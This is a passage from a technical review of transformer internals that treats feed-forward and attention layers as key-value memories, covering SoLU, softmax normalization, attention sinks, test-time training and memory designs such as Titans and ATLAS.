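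The noise calculation doesn't imply this hypothesis. It assumes that each slot holds one random pair, so R measures how much N pairs interfere with one another. The calculation has no term for the number of facts that could share a slot, and a higher R doesn't mean that a function stores more. The threshold calculation weakens the argument further, because a ReLU layer with biases can be selective or unselective, depending on which reduces the training loss.

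The capacity of a slot makes it plausible that several facts share it. *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments on small models, includes a 2024 part on knowledge capacity that trained GPT-2 models on invented biographies and measured how much of the information they learned. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. A slot in GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights, so at that rate it would account for about 3,072 bits. A biography's six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, contain 47.6 bits, which makes roughly 64 people per slot. This figure is an average over a whole model and doesn't show where any fact is stored, but a layer with one fact per slot would leave most of that capacity unused.

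Dugan and colleagues likewise report that trained feed-forward networks store facts at the best possible rate as the number of facts grows, up to a constant factor. They also found a different trade-off from the one Zhong and colleagues found. In their experiments, the more facts a feed-forward network stored for its size, the harder it was for the surrounding transformer to use them. Neither result shows that the shape of the weight function makes sharing possible.

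### The evidence from SoLU

Zhong and colleagues support their hypothesis with an earlier experiment at Anthropic, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (*Softmax Linear Units*, 2022) replaced the usual activation function with SoLU. SoLU multiplies each hidden neuron's score by its softmax weight among the layer's neurons, so large scores suppress small ones. For example, the scores (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Zhong and colleagues treat SoLU as the weight function z·exp(z/τ) and derive a noise-to-signal ratio of about 5N/(d·exp(2√d)), which is even lower than the exponential's. They say that with SoLU, neurons became much more specialized while accuracy fell on the TriviaQA benchmark. They take this as a sign that increasing precision reduces knowledge.

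The original results are more mixed. Elhage and colleagues trained models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, with and without SoLU. The SoLU models' overall loss was similar to that of ordinary models between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger. Across seven benchmarks, the SoLU models seemed worse on TriviaQA and better on arithmetic. Most of the others were similar, including MMLU, a set of exam questions that also require factual knowledge, and the paper reports no systematic trend. One lower score out of seven, offset by a higher one, is weak evidence for a general trade-off.

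Those models also didn't use SoLU on its own. When Elhage and colleagues tried that, the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the larger models suffered more. Adding a layer normalization directly after SoLU removed the penalty. Because layer normalization removes the overall scale of its input, the denominator of the softmax cancels:

LN(z · softmax(z)) = LN(z · exp(z))

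Layer normalization also restores activations that SoLU has made small. In a layer with four neurons, SoLU turns the scores (4, 0, 4, 0) into about (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) and the scores (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0). Layer normalization, before its learned scale and offset, turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1), which removes the difference in strength and gives the two inactive neurons negative weights.

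Elhage and colleagues suspect that the normalization after SoLU lets superposition return. A feature spread over many neurons produces small activations after SoLU, and the normalization enlarges them again when nothing stronger is present. As an informal check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the normalization than before it. This result fits their suspicion, though the check was not blinded.

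To test whether SoLU made neurons more specialized, evaluators spent one to two minutes on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether a single idea explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed was about 35 percent without SoLU and 60 percent with it. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU fell about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU was not responsible for the whole effect. Elhage and colleagues later warned that a neuron can look specialized when strongly active and still respond to unrelated things when weakly active. Features may be present in those weak activations, so the test can't show that the SoLU models had less superposition overall.

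The performance drop before the normalization was added supports Zhong and colleagues better than the TriviaQA score does. A more selective function made the models worse, and the normalization, which partly undid the selection, made them competitive again. Elhage and colleagues regard the recovery as circumstantial evidence for superposition. But they measured general performance, not the number of facts recalled. They had also first added the normalization hoping to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, so some of the recovery may have come from those effects.

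### Activation functions and factual recall

The biography experiments come closer to a direct test, because they measure stored information and change one component at a time. After 1,000 exposures, the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs all reached about the same capacity, but after 100 exposures, GPT-2's was up to 1.3 times Llama's. *Physics of Language Models* traced the difference by changing the Llama design step by step back towards GPT-2. Replacing SiLU with GELU made no noticeable difference. In the larger models, replacing the gated layer with an ordinary two-matrix layer raised capacity, even with SiLU left in place.

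SiLU and GELU have nearly the same shape, so the first comparison provides little evidence about selectivity. Neither it nor the SoLU experiment measures how many facts models of the same size store with ReLU and with a plain exponential. The second comparison involves a real difference in how a slot gets its weight, but the effect disappeared with more training. According to the paper, gated layers are less stable to train and need more time. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2025) again used invented biographies with 100 exposures each, and found that layers mixing information between neighbouring tokens can recover some of the capacity lost through gating. Allen-Zhu attributes the recovery to more efficient and stable training, which supports the earlier paper's explanation.

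*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tests whether a slot's weight has to keep growing as the match improves. It replaces the gated layer's SiLU, which keeps growing roughly linearly, with MemGLU, which rises to a peak. At 9 million and 30 million parameters, with three random seeds each, models trained with the two functions had closely matched training curves. However, suppressing large positive weights in models already trained with SwiGLU made them worse at both sizes. At least in models this small, training can adapt the keys and values to quite different weight functions, but the resulting slots depend on the function they were trained with.

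## What normalization changes

Dividing by the total weight leaves the noise-to-signal ratios from the previous section unchanged, but it changes how the slots affect each other, how long the output vector can be, and what the layer returns when no key matches the query. All of this is visible in the three-slot layer used earlier, with keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1) and values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1).

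### Competition between slots

For the query (1, 0.5), the scores are 2, 1 and −0.5, and the softmax weights are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Suppose training changes the second key so that its score rises from 1 to 2. The first two softmax weights are then both 0.48, so the first slot has lost almost a third of its weight although its key and score have not changed. With ReLU, the second weight rises from 1 to 2 and the first stays at 2.

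In general, if s_j is the score of slot j and a_i is the softmax weight of another slot i, then

∂a_i/∂s_j = −a_i a_j

With softmax, the derivative of one vector's weight with respect to another vector's score is always negative, so raising one score lowers every other weight. With an elementwise function such as ReLU or GELU, that derivative is zero.

Adding or deleting a slot also changes the other slots' weights under softmax, but not in a ReLU layer. A fourth slot with a score of 2 would reduce each of the three original softmax weights by 41 percent, whereas in a ReLU layer it would only add its own term. Deleting a ReLU slot subtracts that slot's weighted value from the layer's output, while deleting a softmax slot also redistributes its weight among the remaining slots.

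### Averages and sums

Softmax weights are positive and add to one, so for any query the output is a weighted average of the values. It therefore lies within their convex hull, which here is the triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The ReLU output for the query (1, 0.5) was (2, 1), which is well outside this triangle.

ReLU weights can be any non-negative number, so ReLU outputs lie in the cone that the values span. For the first two values, the hull is the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cone is the upper-right quadrant. Adding the third value, which points the opposite way, extends the cone to the whole plane. GELU weights can be slightly negative, so the output can fall slightly outside the cone. In a gated layer, the second factor can have either sign, so a slot can subtract its value as strongly as it can add it.

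Averaging also discards information about how well the keys matched overall. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so the scores (2, 1, −0.5) and (−8, −9, −10.5) give identical weights. In the extreme case of a layer with one slot, the softmax weight is 1 for every query, so the layer always returns the same vector. A ReLU layer with one slot returns the value multiplied by the ReLU of the score, so the length of the output depends on the strength of the match. Layer normalization keeps the queries in GPT-2 at roughly constant length, but their direction still varies, so the score does too.

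### Returning nothing

For the query (−1, −2), the scores are −2, −4 and −1. All three are negative, so ReLU returns (0, 0). Softmax gives weights of 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71, and its output is about (−0.45, −0.67), mostly the value of the third slot, which has the highest score. This output has a length of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the softmax output for the well-matched query (1, 0.5).

The ReLU layer returns zero for one-eighth of all query directions. The softmax layer can return zero only if the values cancel, which in this example requires equal weights and happens only when the query is zero. In a layer with thousands of values, more sets of weights make the values cancel, but the keys would have to produce one of those sets whenever no key matched the query. It would be simpler to reserve one slot with a value near zero and give it most of the weight by default. Trained attention heads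 do something very similar, as described below.

### A feed-forward layer with softmax

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether these differences matter for performance in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*. They replaced ReLU with softmax in the feed-forward layers of a small translation model and left the other components unchanged. The model had a width of 512 and 1,024 slots per feed-forward layer, and they trained it on about 153,000 pairs of German and English sentences. BLEU measures the overlap between a model's translations and reference translations. The last column of the table compares the variance of the layer's output with that of the residual stream it is added to.

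| Feed-forward layer | BLEU | Output variance / residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 34.22 | 0.27 |
| Softmax | 33.08 | 0.01 |
| Softmax, then layer normalization | 34.21 | 0.34 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the layer's output. Softmax weights add to one, so the output has little variance, the residual stream dominates it, and the layer's parameters are largely wasted. Adding layer normalization after the softmax layer enlarges the output, and the score recovers.

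The explanation fits the numbers, but it describes a result of training, not a limit of softmax. Making every value vector about five times larger would have raised the variance ratio from 0.01 to 0.27 without any extra normalization. Training could have produced such vectors but evidently didn't.

Shen and colleagues then varied the number of slots from 32 to 4,096. ReLU performed better than plain softmax at every size. Softmax with layer normalization performed about as well as ReLU in the smaller layers but worse at 3,072 and 4,096 slots. They suspect that competition among slots is responsible. In their softmax layers, the top 0.2 percent of slots, or about six in a layer of 3,072, held more than 85 percent of the weight. Each value vector's gradient is proportional to its slot's weight, so the vectors in the remaining slots change little during training. Consistent with this, the value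 vectors of the softmax layers had become similar to one another. Layer normalization reduced the similarity, and ReLU gave the most varied values. Raising the softmax temperature, which should spread the weight more evenly, had little effect on the results.

Shen and colleagues found that a model trained with feed-forward layers and one trained with layer-normalized key-value memories translated about equally well. They conclude that the two kinds of layer are "equivalent", but the layers still compute different functions. Layer normalization removes differences in strength, as it did after SoLU, so the normalized softmax layer can't return a zero vector or signal a weak match with a short one. In the three-slot example, before the learned scale and offset, normalization turns the softmax outputs for (1, 0.5) and (−1, −2) into the same vector, (1, −1), whereas ReLU returned (2, 1) and (0,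 0). A width of two exaggerates the loss, because normalization then preserves only which entry is larger. At a width of 512, it preserves most of the direction but still removes the length.

The evidence for equal performance is also narrow. This comparison used one small dataset and one language pair, with a single score for each design. Shen and colleagues list testing only on translation as a limitation.

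### Attention sinks

Attention layers normally use softmax, and many trained heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, a token that carries almost no information and is usually the first in the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. Its heads gave an average of 46.7 percent of their attention to the first token, and 83 percent in one layer.

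A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's weights must sum to one even when it has nothing relevant to read, so it puts the weight on a token whose value has little effect. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this for one artificial task. Each sequence begins with a fixed marker token, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero.

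The task resembles the behaviour of some real heads. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code and attends to the first token on ordinary prose.

For a single softmax attention layer, the theorem states that as the worst-case error approaches zero, the weight on the marker must approach one at every position except the trigger, with probability as close to one as desired. The proof supposes, for contradiction, that ordinary tokens keep a noticeable share of the weight at a position where the output should be zero. Their contents are random and won't reliably cancel, so the value matrix has to shrink them almost to nothing. But the layer uses the same matrix at the trigger, where it must reproduce those contents, so it can't shrink them. The marker is the only token whose value can safely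 be zero, because its content is never needed.

ReLU attention solves the task exactly with no weight on the marker. Ran-Milo constructs a layer whose scores are positive at the trigger and zero elsewhere, then divides the weights by the number of tokens to turn the sum into an average. As predicted, when trained on 16-token sequences, the softmax model put nearly all its weight on the marker at non-trigger positions, while the ReLU model reached similar accuracy with almost none on it.

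According to Ran-Milo, the proof extends beyond softmax to any attention whose weights always total at least some positive constant, provided that adding a key never raises another key's weight. The guaranteed minimum total, rather than softmax in particular, therefore forces the sink.

The title is broader than the theorems, which cover only this task and networks made only of attention layers. For networks with several layers, the theorems guarantee a sink at one position in at least one layer, and some heads in Ran-Milo's four-layer softmax model had none. In models of about one million parameters, Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all of the sink by changing only the training objective. They conclude that the objective produces the sink, "not the architecture". The two results are compatible, since a softmax head needs a sink only if its training rewards it for sometimes contributing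 nothing.

Evidence from a full-sized model also supports the view that sinks let a head return nothing. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. At the layers tested, moving a head's sink weight onto its 64 most recent tokens did more damage than switching the head off. If the weight on the sink had been an ordinary but unfocused reading of the text, spreading it over nearby tokens should have done less damage.

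### Learned sinks

A model can avoid borrowing a token for this purpose if its designers give each head a sink of its own. In the open-weight gpt-oss models, every head has a learned number b in the denominator of its softmax:

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_l exp(s_l))

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that this lets a head attend to no tokens. An earlier proposal, off-by-one attention, fixes the extra term at 1, which corresponds to b = 0.

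In feed-forward terms, a learned sink is an extra slot with a key of zero, an input bias of b and a value of zero. Its key and value are the same for every prompt, so it is a persistent vector, although its value adds nothing to the sum. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the same computation in gpt-oss, where the model appends b to the scores, applies softmax, and discards the sink's weight without rescaling the others.

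*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the result equals ordinary softmax attention multiplied by a gate:

g = sigmoid(log Σ_l exp(s_l) − b)

The gate is near one when some scores are well above b and near zero when all of them are well below it. With b = 0 in the three-slot example, the gate is 0.91 for the query (1, 0.5) and 0.34 for (−1, −2), so the second query's output shrinks from (−0.45, −0.67) to about (−0.15, −0.23). A learned sink therefore lets the output approach zero, and the output's length again depends on how well the keys match, as it does without normalization, up to the limit set by the values. The slots still share the weight that the sink leaves, so raising one slot's score lowers the weights of the others.

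*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) argues that the sink term is the same for every input, which limits how far a head can adapt to the context. Although b is fixed, the gate varies with the input because it depends on the scores. The head is still restricted because it can lower its total weight only by lowering its scores relative to b.

Recent open models differ on whether to include an attention sink. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the same formula as gpt-oss and notes that a head's attention weights can sum to nearly zero. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a gpt-oss-style sink did not clearly or consistently improve perplexity, and the final design omits it. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3 multiplies the output of its full-attention layers by a gate computed from the input. Qiu and colleagues found that such a gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent,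 but Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their much smaller models.

In the MiniMax test, the learned sink absorbed most of the spare weight in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. One possible reason is that a head that attends to the first token also adds a constant vector to the residual stream if that token's value isn't zero, much as the output bias b2 does in a feed-forward layer. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) notes that the gpt-oss sink has no learned value and so can't supply such a vector, and hypothesizes that these models still use the first token to do so.

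### Attention without the denominator

The simplest way to remove the division by the total weight from attention is to replace softmax with an elementwise function such as ReLU. When Shen and colleagues did this in the self-attention of their translation model, training didn't converge. They attribute this to the length of the text. For n independent standard normal scores and values, a ReLU-weighted sum has variance n/2, so the size of the output changes with the length of the sentence. A feed-forward layer doesn't have this problem, because its number of slots is fixed and W2 can absorb any constant factor.

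Dividing the ReLU weights by a multiple of √(n/2) made training converge, with a BLEU score of 33.19 compared with 34.22 for softmax. The paper attributes this shortfall to overly concentrated weights, but its entropy figures for them contradict each other (3.45 in one table and 0.08 in another). Two additional loss terms raised the score to 34.56. One of them encourages the weights to add up to one, so the version that beat softmax had a soft form of softmax's own constraint. The advantage was larger on long documents, where the ReLU model scored 32.89 and the softmax model 31.74 with texts of up to 1,024 tokens. At 128 tokens the two were level.

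Image models gave a similar result with a simpler correction. Wortsman, Lee and colleagues divided ReLU weights by the sequence length, n, and approached or matched softmax accuracy across small to large models (*Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, 2023). They also tried several other elementwise functions, including GELU and the sigmoid, and none was clearly best. Dividing by n keeps the average weight near 1/n, as softmax does. But n doesn't depend on the scores, so one token's score still has no effect on another's weight, and a head can still return zero. Wortsman and colleagues say they are unsure why the factor helps.

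Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, suggest that it works because it keeps the output finite as the text grows. They give each token the weight sigmoid(s_j − log n), which can also be written as

exp(s_j) / (exp(s_j) + n)

Each token here is normalized against the constant n instead of against the other tokens, as if it had its own sink. For 4,096 tokens with scores near zero, the log n term reduces the total weight from about 2,048, or 0.5 per token, to about 1. Ramapuram and colleagues found that large outputs at the start of training were the main obstacle, especially in language and speech models. When they controlled these outputs with the bias, the position encoding or an extra normalization layer, sigmoid attention matched softmax in their experiments on images, speech and language.

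### Normalization as a stabilizer

Zhong and colleagues conclude that normalization mainly keeps training stable and is not a fundamental requirement. They point to linear attention, where several designs drop the denominator and simply normalize each head's output. They also cite NormFormer, which trains more stably because it adds layer normalization after the nonlinearity of a feed-forward layer.

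Attention can be analysed as a growing memory, in which each new token adds a key-value pair to a running sum. Without a denominator, that sum keeps growing. In a long text, the denominator turns it into something close to a running average. Zhong and colleagues object that this favours older tokens, because the t-th token enters with a factor of only 1/t. But their own update rule also multiplies everything already stored by (t−1)/t at each step. After t steps every token therefore has the same factor, 1/t, and the denominator favours neither old nor new tokens.

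Their conclusion holds up fairly well as an account of performance. Softmax in a feed-forward layer improved once layer normalization fixed the scale of its output, and elementwise attention worked once something kept its scale from growing with the length of the text. None of these experiments shows that weights must sum to exactly one, but they do suggest that attention needs some control of scale. The normalization of each head's output that Zhong and colleagues cite is one such control.

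Stability doesn't explain all the effects of normalization, though. Ran-Milo's theorem holds however a model is trained, because it concerns what a layer with a guaranteed total weight can compute. In Shen and colleagues' largest feed-forward layers, softmax performed worse than ReLU even with layer normalization, which should have fixed any problem with the scale of the output. Competition between slots could explain that gap, but the evidence comes from a single set of training runs on one translation task.

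## Fixed slots and slots computed from the prompt

The weight function and the denominator work the same way wherever the keys and values come from. In a feed-forward layer, gradient descent sets the keys and values during training, whereas an attention head computes them from the tokens of the prompt. Zhong and colleagues describe the feed-forward layer as a persistent, long-term memory and the attention layer as a short-term one, which the model discards once inference ends. By their account, the long-term memory would hold a celebrity's name, and the short-term memory the name of a new person in the prompt.

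| | Fixed slots (feed-forward) | Context slots (attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Gradient descent during training | The forward pass, from each token's residual vector |
| Lifetime | Until someone changes the weights | Until the model finishes with the text |
| Number in one GPT-2 small layer | 3,072 | 12 per token, one in each head |
| Pass information between positions | No | Yes |

Context slots are much smaller than fixed ones. In GPT-2 small, their keys and values have 64 entries each, compared with 768 for fixed slots, so the 12 context slots from one token hold as many numbers as a single fixed slot. An attention layer would need 3,072 tokens to hold as many numbers in its slots as the feed-forward layer next to it, but GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024. Models that accept much longer prompts can pass that point.

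The last row of the table follows from the first. Processing the token "Tower" doesn't change a fixed slot, so the slot can't carry information from "Tower" to "in". A context slot can, because the model computes it at "Tower" and uses it at "in".

### Context in the query

A feed-forward layer has the same slots for every prompt, but its output depends on the context. If the model splits "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Leaning Tower is located in" into the same number of tokens, the final "in" has the same token vector and position vector in both prompts, so its residual stream starts out identical. The first attention layer can then add different vectors to it, because "Eiffel" and "Leaning" produce different context slots. As a result, the first feed-forward layer receives a different query for "in" in each prompt.

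In the three-slot layer from earlier, suppose the query at "in" is (1, 0.5) for the Eiffel Tower and (0.5, 1) for the Leaning Tower. The ReLU weights are 2, 1 and 0 for the Eiffel Tower and 1, 2 and 0.5 for the Leaning Tower, so the outputs are (2, 1) and (0.5, 1.5). The keys and values are the same for both prompts. If we switched off every attention layer, the two queries would be identical in all 12 blocks of GPT-2 small, and the model would give "Paris" the same probability after both prompts.

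A fixed slot can respond to a particular question only if attention has combined the parts of the question in one query vector. Suppose perpendicular unit vectors s and r represent the Eiffel Tower and the relation "located in". A ReLU slot with the key s + r and an input bias of −1.5 contributes only when the query contains both. With s alone, the slot's score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the ReLU gives it zero weight. With both, its score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

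This slot can't respond at the token "Tower", because the words "located in" come later and the mask hides them. It can respond at "in", once attention has brought in s from the subject and r from "located". If its value points towards the vocabulary vector for "Paris", the slot raises the probability of the right answer.

A slot whose key is s alone could instead respond at "Tower" and add the city there, and a later attention head could then move the city to "in". This slot still needs attention to act first, because "Tower" on its own could refer to a tower in London or Pisa as well as Paris. The experiments on stored facts address which of these routes trained models use.

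### Removing context from the query

To find out how much a feed-forward layer depends on this context, one can train a model without it. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, did this at Apple. In their design, every feed-forward layer takes the token's starting vector e as its input instead of the current residual stream h. Each block computes

h ← h + (output of the attention layer) + FF(e)

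with a separate layer normalization of e in each block. The query at "in" is therefore the same in every text. The attention layers still work on the full residual stream, so the model as a whole can use context, but its fixed slots can't.

There are only 128,256 possible queries, one per vocabulary entry, so all the feed-forward outputs can be computed in advance. For a model with 24 blocks and a width of 2,048, the table of outputs has 6.3 billion values and takes up 12.6 gigabytes. It is almost eight times as large as the feed-forward weights it replaces, but it can stay on disk while the model loads only the rows it needs. Jaiswal and colleagues therefore count only the parameters outside the table as active.

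The table compares models after training on 50 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text. Wikitext-2 consists of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.

| Feed-forward input | Total parameters | Active parameters | C4 perplexity | Wikitext-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 737 million | 737 million | 19.7 | 25.5 |
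| Token only | 737 million | 245 million | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| Token only | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.9 | 27.3 |
| Residual stream | 265 million | 265 million | 23.2 | 32.2 |

At 737 million parameters, removing the context raised perplexity by 12 percent on C4 and 18 percent on Wikitext-2. Even with 1.2 billion parameters, the context-free model did worse than the ordinary one with 737 million. It outperformed an ordinary model with a similar number of active parameters, so the lookup table is useful, but it's hard to tell how useful because the comparison doesn't include an attention-only model of the same width.

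Some of the loss may come from reduced depth rather than missing context. In an ordinary transformer, each feed-forward layer can build on the results of earlier ones, but all 24 in MemoryLLM start from the same vector.

Jaiswal and colleagues restored some context in a variant called Flex-MemoryLLM by moving three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a linear module that takes the residual stream as its input. At 1.2 billion parameters, this variant recovered most of the lost performance and came close to the ordinary model after 150 billion training tokens. Most of the feed-forward parameters apparently don't need context, as long as some of the others have it.

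Because there were so few possible queries, Jaiswal and colleagues could also examine every one. In the first layer, tokens with similar slot weights formed recognizable groups, such as punctuation marks, personal names and places. This is useful evidence about fixed slots, but only for single tokens. "Big" and "Ben", for example, would each retrieve the same vectors regardless of the surrounding text, and only attention could combine their information to represent the clock tower in London.

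In another experiment, they multiplied a trained model's feed-forward outputs by a factor that they reduced from 1 to 0.5. Scores fell by 39 percent on the science questions of ARC-Easy and 70 percent on LAMBADA, both of which they classed as recall tasks, and by 1 to 11 percent on tasks they classed as reasoning. They conclude that the fixed slots matter more for recall.

The division into recall and reasoning is doubtful, though. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of passages where people need the whole text to guess it, so the benchmark tests the use of context at least as much as stored knowledge. Two of the four reasoning scores also had little room to fall. The model began at 52 percent on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50, and at 62 percent on BoolQ, where answering "yes" every time would give about the same score.

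### Training examples as slots

Gradient descent writes the fixed slots. The dual form that Irie and colleagues studied lets us trace each update, with training inputs as keys and error signals as values. In ordinary gradient descent, the error signal is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate.

A single update to the second matrix of the three-slot layer shows how this differs from the reading in terms of neurons. For the Eiffel Tower query, the hidden neurons output (2, 1, 0) and the layer returned (2, 1). Suppose the target was (2, 2), the loss is half the squared distance from the target, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is (0, −1), so the error signal is (0, 0.1). Gradient descent adds this vector to each neuron's value, multiplied by that neuron's output:

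- (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.2)
- (0, 1) becomes (0, 1.1)
- (−1, −1) stays the same, because its neuron was inactive

The Leaning Tower query gives the hidden outputs (1, 2, 0.5). With the new values, the layer returns (0.5, 1.9) instead of (0.5, 1.5). The dual form gives the same result but keeps the old matrix of three values and adds one slot with the key (2, 1, 0) and the value (0, 0.1). The dot product of this key with (1, 2, 0.5) is 4, so the new slot adds 4 · (0, 0.1) = (0, 0.4) to the old output.

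These are two descriptions of the same matrix. If we count neurons as slots, the layer has three slots before and after the update, which changes two of them. If we count training examples as slots, the update adds one, and after a thousand such updates the layer would have a thousand. One example can change many neurons, and each neuron accumulates changes from many examples.

What the layer computes doesn't determine the number of training slots, either. Irie and colleagues point out that the same matrix can often be written with fewer key-value pairs. One matrix in their digit classifier has 800 rows and 800 columns, so 800 pairs or fewer can reproduce everything that 384,000 training inputs added to it, but those pairs would no longer correspond to individual images.

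Keeping one slot per training input lets researchers measure which training images resemble a test image in the layer's representation. For each test image, Irie and colleagues added up the weights of the training slots belonging to each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the largest total was the model's answer for 85 percent of the images it classified correctly and 60 percent of those it misclassified. In the first layer, the figures were 75 and 50 percent.

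These totals ignore the error signals, which are the values in this memory. A heavily weighted slot with a tiny error signal contributes almost nothing to the output. When Irie and colleagues included the lengths of the error signals, they found no consistent pattern. The totals therefore measure how similar the images are more than which images produced the answer.

The dual form also explains forgetting as interference between slots. Irie and colleagues trained a classifier on digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 percent. Every slot from the digits is still in the sum, but the clothing slots interfere with them. In one example, a handwritten 1 strongly matched training images of dresses, which shared a label with the digit 3, and the model answered 3. Leaving out the clothing slots would restore the earlier performance, but the trained matrix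 stores only the total, so this requires a record of every input and error signal.

For text, Irie and colleagues used a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model. When the query was a sentence about the role of an ironclad warship, the three training passages with the largest weights came from articles about other warships and had a similar structure. A similarly built sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among them. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat this with a large transformer, and the method doesn't apply to a finished model whose training inputs nobody recorded.

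### Weights that change with the prompt

The algebra behind the dual form also applies to context slots. If an attention head uses the raw scores as its weights, its output for a query q is

Σ_j (k_j·q) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_j^T) q

where v_j k_j^T is the matrix of all products of an entry of v_j with an entry of k_j. The expression in brackets is a single matrix, to which each new token adds one such product. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, call a matrix of this kind fast weights, because it changes with every token, and call the ordinary trained parameters slow weights.

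In a GPT-2 small head, the matrix would be 64 by 64, or 4,096 numbers, however long the text. Separate keys and values already take up that much space after 32 tokens. Without softmax, the larger store brings no benefit, since both versions compute the same function. Irie and Gershman note that softmax makes the growing memory worthwhile because it can discriminate sharply among many keys. The contrast between a fixed and a growing number of slots therefore depends partly on the weight function.

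A feed-forward layer can also contain fast weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets a model change the last matrix of an ordinary gated layer while it processes a prompt, so each slot's key stays fixed and its value changes. *Select-TTT* (2026) builds on this method and also changes only the values.

The model processes the text in chunks. It applies the current matrix to a chunk and then updates the matrix before going on to the next. If z_t is the vector of hidden-neuron outputs at an earlier token t and η is the learning rate, the update adds η u_t z_t^T for every token in the chunk. In the simplest version, u_t is the vocabulary vector of the token that follows t. The layer's output for new hidden outputs z is then

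W2 z + η Σ_t (z_t·z) u_t

where t runs over all tokens in earlier chunks. The first term is the original sum over fixed slots. The second is unnormalized attention over context slots, with hidden outputs as keys and following tokens as values. Once its values can change, the feed-forward layer is a memory of both kinds, and it passes information between positions. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes this whole family of methods as keeping a compact state that earlier tokens write and later tokens read. It updates the same matrix but replaces u_t with the hidden state at the next position.

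Feng and colleagues prove that this can help a model complete a repeated pattern. Suppose a first name and surname appear together early in a document, and the first name appears again later. Under their assumptions, the update raises the surname's score and leaves the scores of other tokens almost unchanged. If the stored value were the vector of the first name itself, the surname's score would barely rise.

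One of the theorem's assumptions is that, on average, the two appearances of the name produce similar hidden outputs and unrelated tokens contribute nothing. This is close to assuming that the lookup works. As in the example of the two towers, the same token can give a feed-forward layer quite different queries in different contexts, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem. Feng and colleagues report that, after some further training, the method improved a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best, which is possible because the unchanged attention layers handle the connections within a chunk.

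Other designs add a separate network whose weights change as the text goes on. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, train such a network during inference to return a token's value when given its key. If the network is a single matrix M and the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent adds

θ (v_t − M k_t) k_t^T

where θ is the learning rate. The memory stores only the part of the value that it failed to predict. If M already returns v_t for the key k_t, nothing changes. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise". They also carry over part of the previous update, because otherwise the memory might miss important tokens that come just after a surprising one. When the memory has several layers with nonlinearities between them, its changes no longer add up to a simple list of key-value pairs.

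ATLAS, a successor to Titans, updates its memory to reduce the error over a window of recent tokens instead of only the latest one. In both designs, gradient descent writes to the memory during inference, so long-term storage can no longer be told apart from short-term storage by how it is written, only by how long it lasts. In *ATLAS*, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "test time memorization" to "test time training", because normally nothing learned from one text carries over to the next once the memory has been cleared. Only the memory's trained starting point and the rest of the model persist.

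The Titans paper reports results on contexts of more than 2 million tokens, and the ATLAS paper reports an accuracy above 80 percent at 10 million tokens on BABILong, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts. Both figures come from the designers. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, notes that the Titans paper came without code and left several design choices open, which made its results difficult to reproduce.

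Titans also keeps ordinary attention over a limited window of tokens, and it has a set of learned vectors that are the same for every input, like the persistent vectors that Sukhbaatar and colleagues added to self-attention in 2019. It therefore combines persistent vectors with context slots and a memory that changes as the model processes the text.

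## Transformers built with persistent memory vectors

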